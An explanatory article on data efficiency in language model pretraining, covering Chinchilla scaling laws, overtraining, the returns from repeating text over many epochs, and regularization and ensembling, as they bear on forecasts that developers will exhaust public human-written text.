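# Data-efficiency gains in language model training and the exhaustion of public text

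## What is data efficiency, and why does it bear on the supply of text?

Data efficiency is a measure of how well a language model learns to predict text from a given amount of it. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, mostly from the public web, adjusting it to make the piece that actually came next more likely. Newer models have generally needed more text than older ones, and people do not write nearly fast enough to keep up. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that each year web text grows by about 3 percent, while the computation used for training quadruples.

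In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the effective stock of public human-written text is about 400 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), after discounting low-quality pages and allowing for repeated use. They expected developers to train on datasets of that size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. A summary by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the forecast, puts the stock at 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

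Text can be reused after training, so exhaustion here means that one training run already includes all the usable text and the next run cannot include more. If a method reached the same accuracy with half as much text, developers could train better models on the same stock. How much better depends on the size of these gains and on whether they hold for the largest models.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

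In ordinary English, a token is about 0.8 words, or four bytes, so 400 trillion tokens is about 320 trillion words. The number of unique tokens is the size of the dataset, however many times developers train on it. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. Training for four epochs on 1 trillion unique tokens means training on 4 trillion tokens in total, but it requires only 1 trillion tokens of text.

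Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and large models have billions or trillions of them. For every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured on text the developers kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent on the right token.

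Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that. The total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Repeated tokens cost exactly as much as fresh ones.

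### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. The best known comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

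L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It stays above zero because even that predictor can't always guess the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. The supply of text enters the formula only through B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These turned out to be somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made matters worse. Their own fit is

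L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Doubling the text reduces the data term by 22 percent. The next doubling reduces what is left by another 22 percent but requires twice as much new text, which is why better models have needed so much data.

In every run used to fit the formula, the model trained on less than one epoch of its data, so D counts fresh tokens. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, a law of this kind gives the same answer for a trillion fresh tokens as for a trillion tokens made up of repeats. Developers who repeat text therefore have to track unique tokens and epochs separately.

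### Compute-optimal training and overtraining

With compute fixed, a model with twice the parameters can train on only half the tokens. Compute-optimal training is the split that gives the lowest loss. It lies where moving a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, no longer helps, and a line of calculus puts that point at

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For Chinchilla, both sides come to 0.028 under the corrected constants, so the model is almost exactly at the optimum. Since α and β are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter at any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the derivation.

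This result did much to make text scarce. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised using only 1.8 times as many tokens for a tenfold rise in compute. The Chinchilla rule requires about 3.2 times as many. Older flagship models such as GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Chinchilla used the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

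Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so they can save money overall by shrinking the model and training it on more text to compensate, which is called overtraining. Suppose a developer spent Chinchilla's compute budget on a model with 31 billion parameters and 3.1 trillion tokens, five times the optimal ratio. The corrected formula predicts a loss only 0.007 higher than Chinchilla's from a model less than half the size, but training takes 2.2 times as much text.

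Epoch AI lists 214 training tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B. Among models that anyone can download, this ratio grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of five would cause the stock of public text to be fully used a year earlier.

Overtraining makes sense while text is plentiful. In data-constrained training, the scarce input is unique text rather than compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) observes that extra compute then allows only more passes over the same tokens, unless developers find a better use for it.

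### The data-efficiency multiplier

Kim and colleagues give the usual way to measure such improvements. If a new method reaches some loss with D unique tokens, and a baseline method would need D′ unique tokens to reach the same loss, then D′ is the effective data and D′/D is the data-efficiency multiplier.

Here is a baseline curve from the corrected Chinchilla formula, for a model with 70 billion parameters and a single pass over the text:

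| Unique tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.984 |
| 2 trillion | 1.965 |
| 4 trillion | 1.950 |
| 8 trillion | 1.938 |

If a method trained a model of the same size to a loss of 1.950 on 1 trillion tokens, and the baseline needs 4 trillion, the method's multiplier would be 4.

This fourfold gain corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.034. The curve is so flat here that an error of 0.01 in the loss, in either direction, would put the multiplier anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.2. Even with unlimited text, a 70-billion-parameter baseline would not reach a loss below 1.899, so a method that did would have no multiplier on this curve. Kim and colleagues avoid that problem by tuning the baseline's model size, number of epochs and learning rate at each of four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and drawing the curve through those points.

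A multiplier means little unless the reader knows the baseline. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a multiplier of about 12.9 over nanochat, a simple public training recipe, for a method that combines the predictions of many models trained on the same 100 million tokens. But the strongest conventional method tested in the paper, a plain ensemble of eight models, has a multiplier of about 10 over the same baseline. Measured against that ensemble, the new method's multiplier is roughly 1.3. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the larger one will probably overestimate how much of the gain is new.

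The choice of baseline also affects the forecast. The effective stock already includes an allowance for repeated use. A multiplier that compares a many-epoch method with a single-pass baseline also includes the benefit of repetition, so multiplying the stock by it would count that benefit twice.

### Fewer tokens, less compute, better text, more text

Improving data efficiency means needing fewer unique tokens to train a model. Needing less compute, having better text and having more text are different improvements, though they are easily confused with it.

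In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) separate data from compute by treating better algorithms as if they enlarged the model or the dataset. A method might make N parameters perform as well as 2N, or D tokens as well as 2D, and either change doubles what they call effective compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The need for text cannot be worked out from this rate alone, because using parameters more efficiently does not reduce the number of tokens needed. Villalobos and colleagues, who cite the same work, say they do not know what fraction of the progress comes from using less data.

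Mixture-of-experts models save compute but not data. Such a model has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it uses a small share of its parameters at a time. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained one with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a conventional "dense" model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's performance with less than a seventh of the compute, but both trained on the same 1 trillion tokens, so its data-efficiency multiplier was about 1. The method can even increase the demand for text. At about 3 × 10^20 operations, the largest amount of compute used to fit the paper's formulas, the best mixture-of-experts model needs roughly 1.6 times as many tokens as the best dense model.

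Ensembling uses more compute to learn more from the same text. Kim and colleagues trained five models of 1.4 billion parameters separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions, which gave a data-efficiency multiplier of 3.75 over their baseline. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset that small calls for a model with 10 million parameters. The ensemble has 7 billion, so each pass over the text takes 700 times as much compute as it would with the smaller model, and training takes many passes. The method makes sense only when fresh text is scarce.

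Using better text changes the dataset, not the training method. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in diversity, redundancy and quality. The effect on training can be large. In an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, small models trained on a 2025 dataset matched the benchmark scores of models trained on a 2019 dataset with a twelfth of the compute. Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7.

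Those are savings in compute, though. Most of the newer datasets are made by discarding text from the same crawl of the web. If a filter kept only one token in twenty, and each was worth ten of the old ones, the remaining text would be worth half as much as the original dataset. The filter would still help a developer short of compute, who could train on fewer tokens, but it would leave a developer short of text worse off.

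More text enlarges the stock without changing what a model learns from each token. Private messages and closed social platforms are the obvious reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this text could bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens and delay the bottleneck by a year and a half. They thought large-scale use unlikely because of privacy law, lower quality and the number of companies that hold the data. Text that a model generates from an existing corpus is a borderline case. It adds tokens but no human writing, so its value can be included in the same multiplier, provided D counts only the human-written tokens it was generated from.

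## How much text can larger models and repeated passes save?

A developer who has spare compute but no more text can train a larger model on the same text or make more passes over it. Both usually lower the loss, so both can substitute for fresh text. Under the Chinchilla law, extra parameters can save only a limited amount of text. Extra passes also have a limit, and experiments in 2026 showed that larger models reach it sooner.

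### The limit on trading parameters for text

In the Chinchilla law, adding parameters shrinks the parameter term A/N^α without changing the data term B/D^β. A developer can then use less text, letting the data term grow by the same amount, and keep the loss constant. Unlimited parameters would remove the parameter term, and the data term could grow to equal the original reducible loss.

The saving depends on how large the parameter term was to begin with. Rearranged, the condition for compute-optimal training is

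A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β

so the reducible loss is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. A model with unlimited parameters and a smaller dataset D∞ has the same loss when

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

B cancels, and taking the root gives

D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The limit is about 8.5 with the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) and about 7.1 with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

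| Parameters | Text saved, original constants | Text saved, refit | Training compute, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times as many | 6.0 times | 5.3 times | 19 times as much |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times | Unlimited |

Half the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in parameters. After that, the compute needed for further savings rises steeply. The limit does not depend on A, B or the size of the dataset, and other fits give similar limits. The exponents fitted to filtered web text in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) give a limit of 7.9. The exponents in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) give 8.5.

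*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, uses this limit to compare models with people. It estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train the largest models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A roughly tenfold saving would close very little of that gap, so the essay concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

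The limit is higher for a model that starts out overtrained, because such a model has too few parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives the ratios for 257 published models. The median conventional model with 10 to 100 billion parameters was trained on 210 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. For a 70-billion-parameter model at that ratio, the parameter term in the refitted law is 0.081 and the data term is 0.032. Using ten times as many parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of 11 and slightly reduce the training compute. However, the developer would lose the benefit of overtraining, because the larger model would cost about ten times as much to run.

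These figures also rely on the law where it fits badly. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times the parameters and 3.5 times less text has about 0.6 tokens per parameter. A model with a hundred times the parameters has 0.04. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because the losses were far higher than the formula could explain. The savings in the lower rows of the table are therefore probably too high for a single pass.

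Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, noticed the same weakness. In the Chinchilla law, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the dataset has one token or a billion. They changed the law so that extra parameters help less once a model is too large for its dataset. With their constants, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 2.2. But Lovelace and colleagues found that this correction was mostly making up for a badly fitting baseline. When they refitted the baseline to the 2023 paper's single-pass runs, the constant that controls the correction rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which in effect switches it off. So the ceiling of 7 or 8 may be too high, but nobody has a reliable lower figure.

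### The value of another pass

The standard law for repeated text comes from the same 2023 paper. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what is left to learn from a token each time it trains on it, so each pass is worth a little less than the one before. The fitted decline is about 6 percent per pass. Adding up the passes gives, to a good approximation,

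effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at 15.4. When R is small, this is almost U × (1 + R), as if every pass brought fresh text. As R grows, it levels off at U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the dataset.

Four passes over a dataset (R = 3) are therefore equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 passes to 10.6 times as much, and 40 passes to 15.2 times as much. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times the compute but adds the equivalent of less than five datasets of fresh text.

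In direct tests, the first few passes over the same text work nearly as well as training on new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The common rule that developers can repeat text about four times with little increase in loss comes from this result.

The formula can't describe what happens when models make many more passes over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss of some models fall and then rise again, and for models trained for 44 passes the formula predicted a loss well below the actual one. They excluded the runs they could identify as failures when fitting the formula, and they wrote that it does not account for extra passes doing harm.

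### When another pass does harm

A model that trains on the same text too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorize the text and its predictions on new text get worse. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with single passes over the same text. In about a quarter of the comparisons, repetition made the model worse than a single pass did. A law in which the benefit of repetition only levels off cannot produce this result, whatever the value of R*.

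Lovelace and colleagues handle this by counting repeated tokens as fresh and then adding a separate penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. The fit used models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. It gave a value of about 0.023 for P. With this one constant, the law explains 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for the 2023 law fitted to the same runs. A version with four constants explains over 99 percent. In that version, the penalty grows roughly as the number of repeats to the power of 1.7.

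The figures below are what the two laws give for a model with about 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, using the original R* and the four-constant penalty. Each figure is the number of passes' worth of fresh text that would produce the same loss.

| Passes over the text | Law that levels off | Law with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 2.8 |

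The laws' predictions agree for four passes. After 16 passes, the model has used twice as much compute as after eight, but its loss is higher. It overfits early because it has less than one unique token per parameter.

The penalty also changes how a developer should spend compute. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting slightly more of it into extra passes than into extra parameters. Lovelace and colleagues compared three scaling laws by training the best model under each for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The plain Chinchilla law led to a model with 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes, that reached a loss of 3.02. The 2023 law from Muennighoff and colleagues led to 950 million parameters, seven passes and a loss of 2.96. The new law led to 2.2 billion parameters, three passes and a loss of 2.88.

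These numbers depend on the training recipe. In the same paper, much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters close to zero, reduced P by about 70 percent.

### Larger models reach the turning point sooner

Chai and Xiong measured the turning point directly by training models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. For the five larger sizes, from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, the loss was lowest after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 passes. For the three smallest, with 14 to 59 million parameters, the loss had not clearly started to rise by 64 passes.

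On a separate grid of models with 23 to 361 million parameters, they compared each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss depended almost entirely on R × N/U, the number of repeats divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. This is the same quantity as in the simpler penalty above, though the two groups used different text and training methods. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of fresh text at every size. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about

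2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes repeats. That is four to five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

They differ from Lovelace and colleagues on how to use more compute. Under Lovelace and colleagues' fitted law, it is best to increase model size and the number of passes together, up to a limit. For 500 million unique tokens, that limit is 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and any more compute makes the loss worse. But their grid did not include models with fewer than five training tokens per parameter, the range in which the 2.2-billion-parameter model above did so well. The two results are compatible if the loss rises past the limit and then falls again in much larger models.

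Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, show that a repetition count that works well for a small model can greatly hurt a large one. They repeated a corpus of 100 million tokens and added fresh web text to make up a fifth of the training tokens. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes gave a loss about 0.52 lower than 16 across six random seeds, and a second test with six new seeds gave almost the same result. Four passes were also worse than eight. On court opinions, training a 520-million-parameter model with the count that was best at 80 million parameters raised the loss by 2.5, enough to ruin the model.

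Even so, larger models can make better use of a small corpus if developers stop training before the models overfit. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) reported over 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce corpus, such as German text, with plentiful English text. The larger models overfitted sooner, but reached a lower loss before they did. Models could make 15 to 20 passes over the scarce corpus because they kept training on fresh text in between. This helps with a small language or a specialist subject, but it requires other fresh text, which a developer who had used up the public web would no longer have.

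### Do larger datasets tolerate more repetition?

Larger datasets can be repeated more times if the model stays the same size, because more unique tokens per parameter delay overfitting. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, prove a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler model. In their proof, each extra pass helps nearly as much as fresh data until the number of passes approaches the logarithm of the dataset's size, and beyond that it adds almost nothing. In their language-model experiments, with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the number of passes at which repetition stopped helping also rose with the logarithm of the dataset's size. However, the proof assumes a constant learning rate. With a learning rate that falls during training, as is usual for language models, the benefit of repetition has a ceiling that does not grow with the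 dataset.

The advantage mostly disappears when developers enlarge the model along with the dataset, as they usually do. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, and the best number of passes over web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated specialist text within a larger mixture at a fixed ratio of over 100 training tokens per parameter. The best number of passes rose slightly with model size and hardly changed with the amount of unique specialist text.

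Using models with 14 to 600 million parameters, Qin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They keep the form of the 2023 law but let R* vary, and find that it shrinks as models grow and as tokens per parameter increase. In their fit, the two effects combine so that R* depends almost entirely on dataset size, falling by a little over 60 percent for every tenfold increase in data. They estimate that the four-epoch rule holds only for models with around 3 billion parameters trained at the Chinchilla ratio.

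There is good reason to doubt this trend. The value of a repeat was inferred by working backwards from a fitted loss curve, and the single-pass fit has a typical error of about 4 percent of the loss. Where the curve is flat, a far smaller error can change the inferred amount of text severalfold. Chai and Xiong tried the same method on their own runs and found no consistent trend with tokens per parameter. When they read the values off measured curves instead, repeats became more valuable as tokens per parameter rose.

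### A corpus of trillions of tokens

The laws disagree wildly at the scale that matters for the supply of text. Take a corpus of 10 trillion unique tokens and a model with 500 billion parameters, or 20 unique tokens per parameter:

| Law | What repetition would be worth |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Four passes are worth 3.7, and unlimited passes 16.4 |
| Chai and Xiong | Nine or ten passes are worth about five |
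| Qin and colleagues | Unlimited passes are worth about 1.25 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, four constants | A second pass raises the loss |

The last result occurs because a second pass would add more through the fitted penalty than it would remove from the data term. With so much text, the data term in that fit is only about 0.014, and a second pass would reduce it by less than 0.004. The penalty grows with scale at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and here it would add about 0.014.

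That is almost certainly too pessimistic. The same formula predicts that four passes over 44 billion tokens would raise the loss of an 8.7-billion-parameter model by nearly 2 percent, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured an increase of 0.5 percent. When Lovelace and colleagues fit the one-constant law to the 2023 runs, they also get a value of P about eight times smaller. They say they cannot confirm their exponents at frontier scale. The measured increase in loss from repetition also seems to shrink as models and their data grow together. Chai and Xiong ran tests in which half the training tokens came from web text repeated eight times, and found that the extra loss was a third smaller at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million.

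Two to four passes over a corpus of this size would therefore probably keep most of their value if the model has at least 10 or 20 unique tokens per parameter. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, four epochs at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter caused no overfitting. The case for ten or more passes depends on extrapolating from models a thousand times smaller.

The savings from extra parameters and from repeated passes also can't simply be multiplied, so a limit of 7 for the first and 16 for the second doesn't imply that text can go more than 100 times as far. Extra parameters save text by lowering the number of unique tokens per parameter, which makes a model overfit sooner. At the 210 tokens per parameter typical of mid-sized models, a developer can make many passes over the text, but only because they have chosen a small model that needs a lot of it.

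Villalobos and colleagues allow for a fivefold gain from repetition in their forecast. That gain would take about six passes under the 2023 law and about nine under the law of Chai and Xiong. Both are more passes than anyone has shown to work on trillions of tokens.

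## Can stronger regularization and ensembling get more from the same text?

Larger models and extra passes over the data stop helping once a model overfits, so limiting overfitting should allow a model to learn more from the same text. Regularization techniques make a model less likely to memorize its training data. Ensembling averages the predictions of separately trained models, which removes some of the remaining errors. Both methods date from when researchers trained many times on small datasets. In experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, combining them was about as effective as using four to five times as much text.

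### Weight decay

After many passes, a model has learned most of the patterns it can find that also occur in other text, such as grammar and widely repeated facts. It can still lower its error on the training text by memorizing particular passages.

Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking every parameter slightly at each training step. Before adding the adjustment learned from the text, the training program multiplies each parameter by

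1 − η × λ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, parameters shrink by 0.01 percent per step. The intuition is that a pattern found in thousands of passages keeps pushing the parameters in the same direction, so it survives the shrinking. A quirk of one passage gets a push only once per epoch and mostly fades in between.

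Kim and colleagues tested this on 200 million tokens of filtered web text. For their standard recipe, they kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each of four model sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The best loss was 3.75, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

They then tuned weight decay too. For each model size, they changed one setting at a time until no single change lowered the loss. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. The best number of epochs doubled at every size, from eight to 16 for the two smaller models and from four to eight for the two larger ones. Larger models now always did better, and the loss closely followed

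L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Doubling the size of the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43, the predicted loss of an infinitely large one. The model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of that limit.

Each model size needs its own tuning. When the researchers used the smallest model's best weight decay for all four sizes, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew.

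Two other groups have found the same effect. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, strong weight decay and retuning reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 on 100 million tokens. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest to reach the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text, started from a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Without enough regularization, that model did worse than one with 1.4 billion parameters. With heavy weight decay, the larger model did better, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, helped further.

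### Averaging several models

To build an ensemble, Kim and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of passages. For each possible next token, they averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities, then converted the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging partly cancels mistakes peculiar to one model but doesn't remove those common to all of them.

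Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, express this as a formula. For K models,

ensemble loss = shared error + (loss of one model − shared error)/K

They derive it for squared error in a simplified model and show that it holds approximately for the loss used in language modelling. It also fits the earlier experiments well. A single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and ensembles of these models approached 3.34 as more were added. An ensemble of three beat 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size.

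A large ensemble can perform better when its members are individually worse. When Kim and colleagues trained each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, the loss of a single model rose from 3.57 to 3.71, but the limit for the ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27. By the formula above, the overfitted models give a lower loss once the ensemble has more than three members. An ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32, almost exactly what the formula gives.

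The theory of Yang and colleagues explains why. As training continues, the error that the models share stays bounded, while the error specific to each model grows with the square root of training time. Averaging removes most of the model-specific error, so a larger ensemble can benefit from longer training. Depending on the statistics of the data, the best training time grows in proportion to the number of models, grows with the two-thirds power of that number, or stays constant. A developer with 100 times as much compute should therefore use 10, 16 or 100 times as many models, respectively.

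These exponents come from a very simple model with as many parameters as training examples and no noise in its targets, so they are weak evidence about the exponents for language models. But the same paper also tests real language models. On 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four beat a single model of twice the width by 0.16 at equal compute.

The members of an ensemble must train independently. Kim and colleagues also trained ten models jointly to optimize their combined prediction, but this beat a single model by only 0.02. They cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model tends to learn one of several useful clues in the data, and that separately trained models learn different ones. If that is right, a mixture-of-experts model will not bring the same benefit, because its sub-networks all train together.

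### Measured and extrapolated savings

Larger members also make better ensembles. For infinitely many members of infinite size, Kim and colleagues estimate a loss of 3.17. Here are their multipliers at 200 million tokens:

| Recipe | Data-efficiency multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 1 | Measured |
| One regularized model, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | Measured |
| One regularized model, infinitely large | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
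| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 | Measured |
| Infinitely many models, infinitely large | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

The measured multiplier of 3.75 matches the baseline's loss only by coincidence. Even the measured multipliers involve some curve fitting, because the researchers had to estimate how much text the baseline would need to reach the same loss. But they did train the models, and the baseline would need less than 800 million tokens, well within the range they tested.

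The 5.17 multiplier depends on two further extrapolations. For each of four model sizes, the researchers fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five members and extended it to infinitely many. They then fitted a second curve through the four limits and extended it to infinite model size. Repeating the single-model experiments with different random seeds changed the 3.43 limit by at most 0.02. The researchers did not run the same check on the 3.17 limit, where an error of 0.02 would change the multiplier by 0.3 or 0.4. They advise readers to treat all the limits as rough estimates.

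These multipliers exclude the benefit of simply repeating text, since the baseline already repeats its text as many times as is useful. The baseline could still be a little weak, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model had only 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. The researchers noticed this only after finishing most of the experiments. They expect a better design to help every recipe, not just the baseline.

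### Does the multiplier stay the same on larger datasets?

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each recipe, they drew a curve through its four best losses or estimated limits:

L = E + A/D^α

The exponents α were between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors E between 1.89 and 1.96. Suppose that two recipes have exactly the same exponent and floor. The new recipe on D tokens matches the old one on D′ tokens when

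A_new/D^α = A_old/D′^α

Rearranging gives

D′/D = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α)

The right-hand side does not depend on D, so the new recipe saves the same share of text at every dataset size.

The losses at 200 million tokens are consistent with the reported 5.17. Subtracting a floor of 1.92 leaves a reducible loss of 1.83 for the standard recipe and 1.25 for the best one, a ratio of 1.46. Raising this ratio to the power of 1/0.235 gives about 5. The same calculation gives 2.3 for a single regularized model.

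Raising to a power of more than four magnifies small errors. If the old recipe had an exponent of 0.24 and the new one 0.23, the multiplier would fall to about 3 by 10 trillion tokens, but if the exponents were swapped, it would rise to about 8.

Differences in the floor matter even more. With equal floors and exponents, the two recipes would differ in loss by only about 0.05 at 10 trillion tokens, less than the 0.07 spread among the fitted floors. There is good theoretical reason to expect equal floors, because any sound method should predict as well as possible given unlimited text and compute. But the experiments can't confirm this, because each curve has three constants and only four points. On the largest dataset, even the biggest model had only about one unique token per parameter, so it was further from the infinite-size limit and the estimate of that limit depends more on extrapolation.

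A different formula fits the same results better and leads to a very different floor. In the Chinchilla law, more text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that the benefit actually grows with the model, because a small model can't make full use of the extra text. The paper proposes a law called SoftQ, where U is the number of unique tokens:

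L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The two terms inside the brackets act as a soft bottleneck. When the model is much too small for the text, the first term dominates and more text hardly helps, and when text is scarce the second dominates. The constant ρ controls how sharp the transition between them is. Fitted to models trained on 100 to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. It also fits the losses of Kim and colleagues about five times more closely than that form does.

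For an infinitely large model, the fitted SoftQ law becomes

L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

with U in billions. At 200 million tokens this gives 3.06, while Kim and colleagues estimate 3.43 on their own data. At 10 trillion, SoftQ gives 1.02 and their curve gives about 2.0. The SoftQ floor is almost certainly too low, since the corrected Chinchilla law has a floor of 1.82. A law can evidently fit small datasets almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about large ones, so the fivefold gain at 200 million tokens is much better supported than its persistence at 10 trillion.

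### Hiding part of the input

The SoftQ paper also tests masked-input regularization (MIR). The model trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with a random share of its tokens replaced by a blank symbol, and predicts the next token both times. Hiding tokens makes it harder to recognize a passage by its exact wording, so the model has to rely more on patterns that also apply to other text. MIR takes about twice as much compute per training step but doesn't change how the finished model runs.

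Adding MIR to strong weight decay lowered the loss for all five model sizes and all five random seeds. The improvement on 100 million tokens of web text grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. MIR also lowered the loss on computer code, with settings tuned only on web text. On web text, much of the largest improvement came where the next token was common but the words before it were unusual, such as rare names or a mixture of alphabets.

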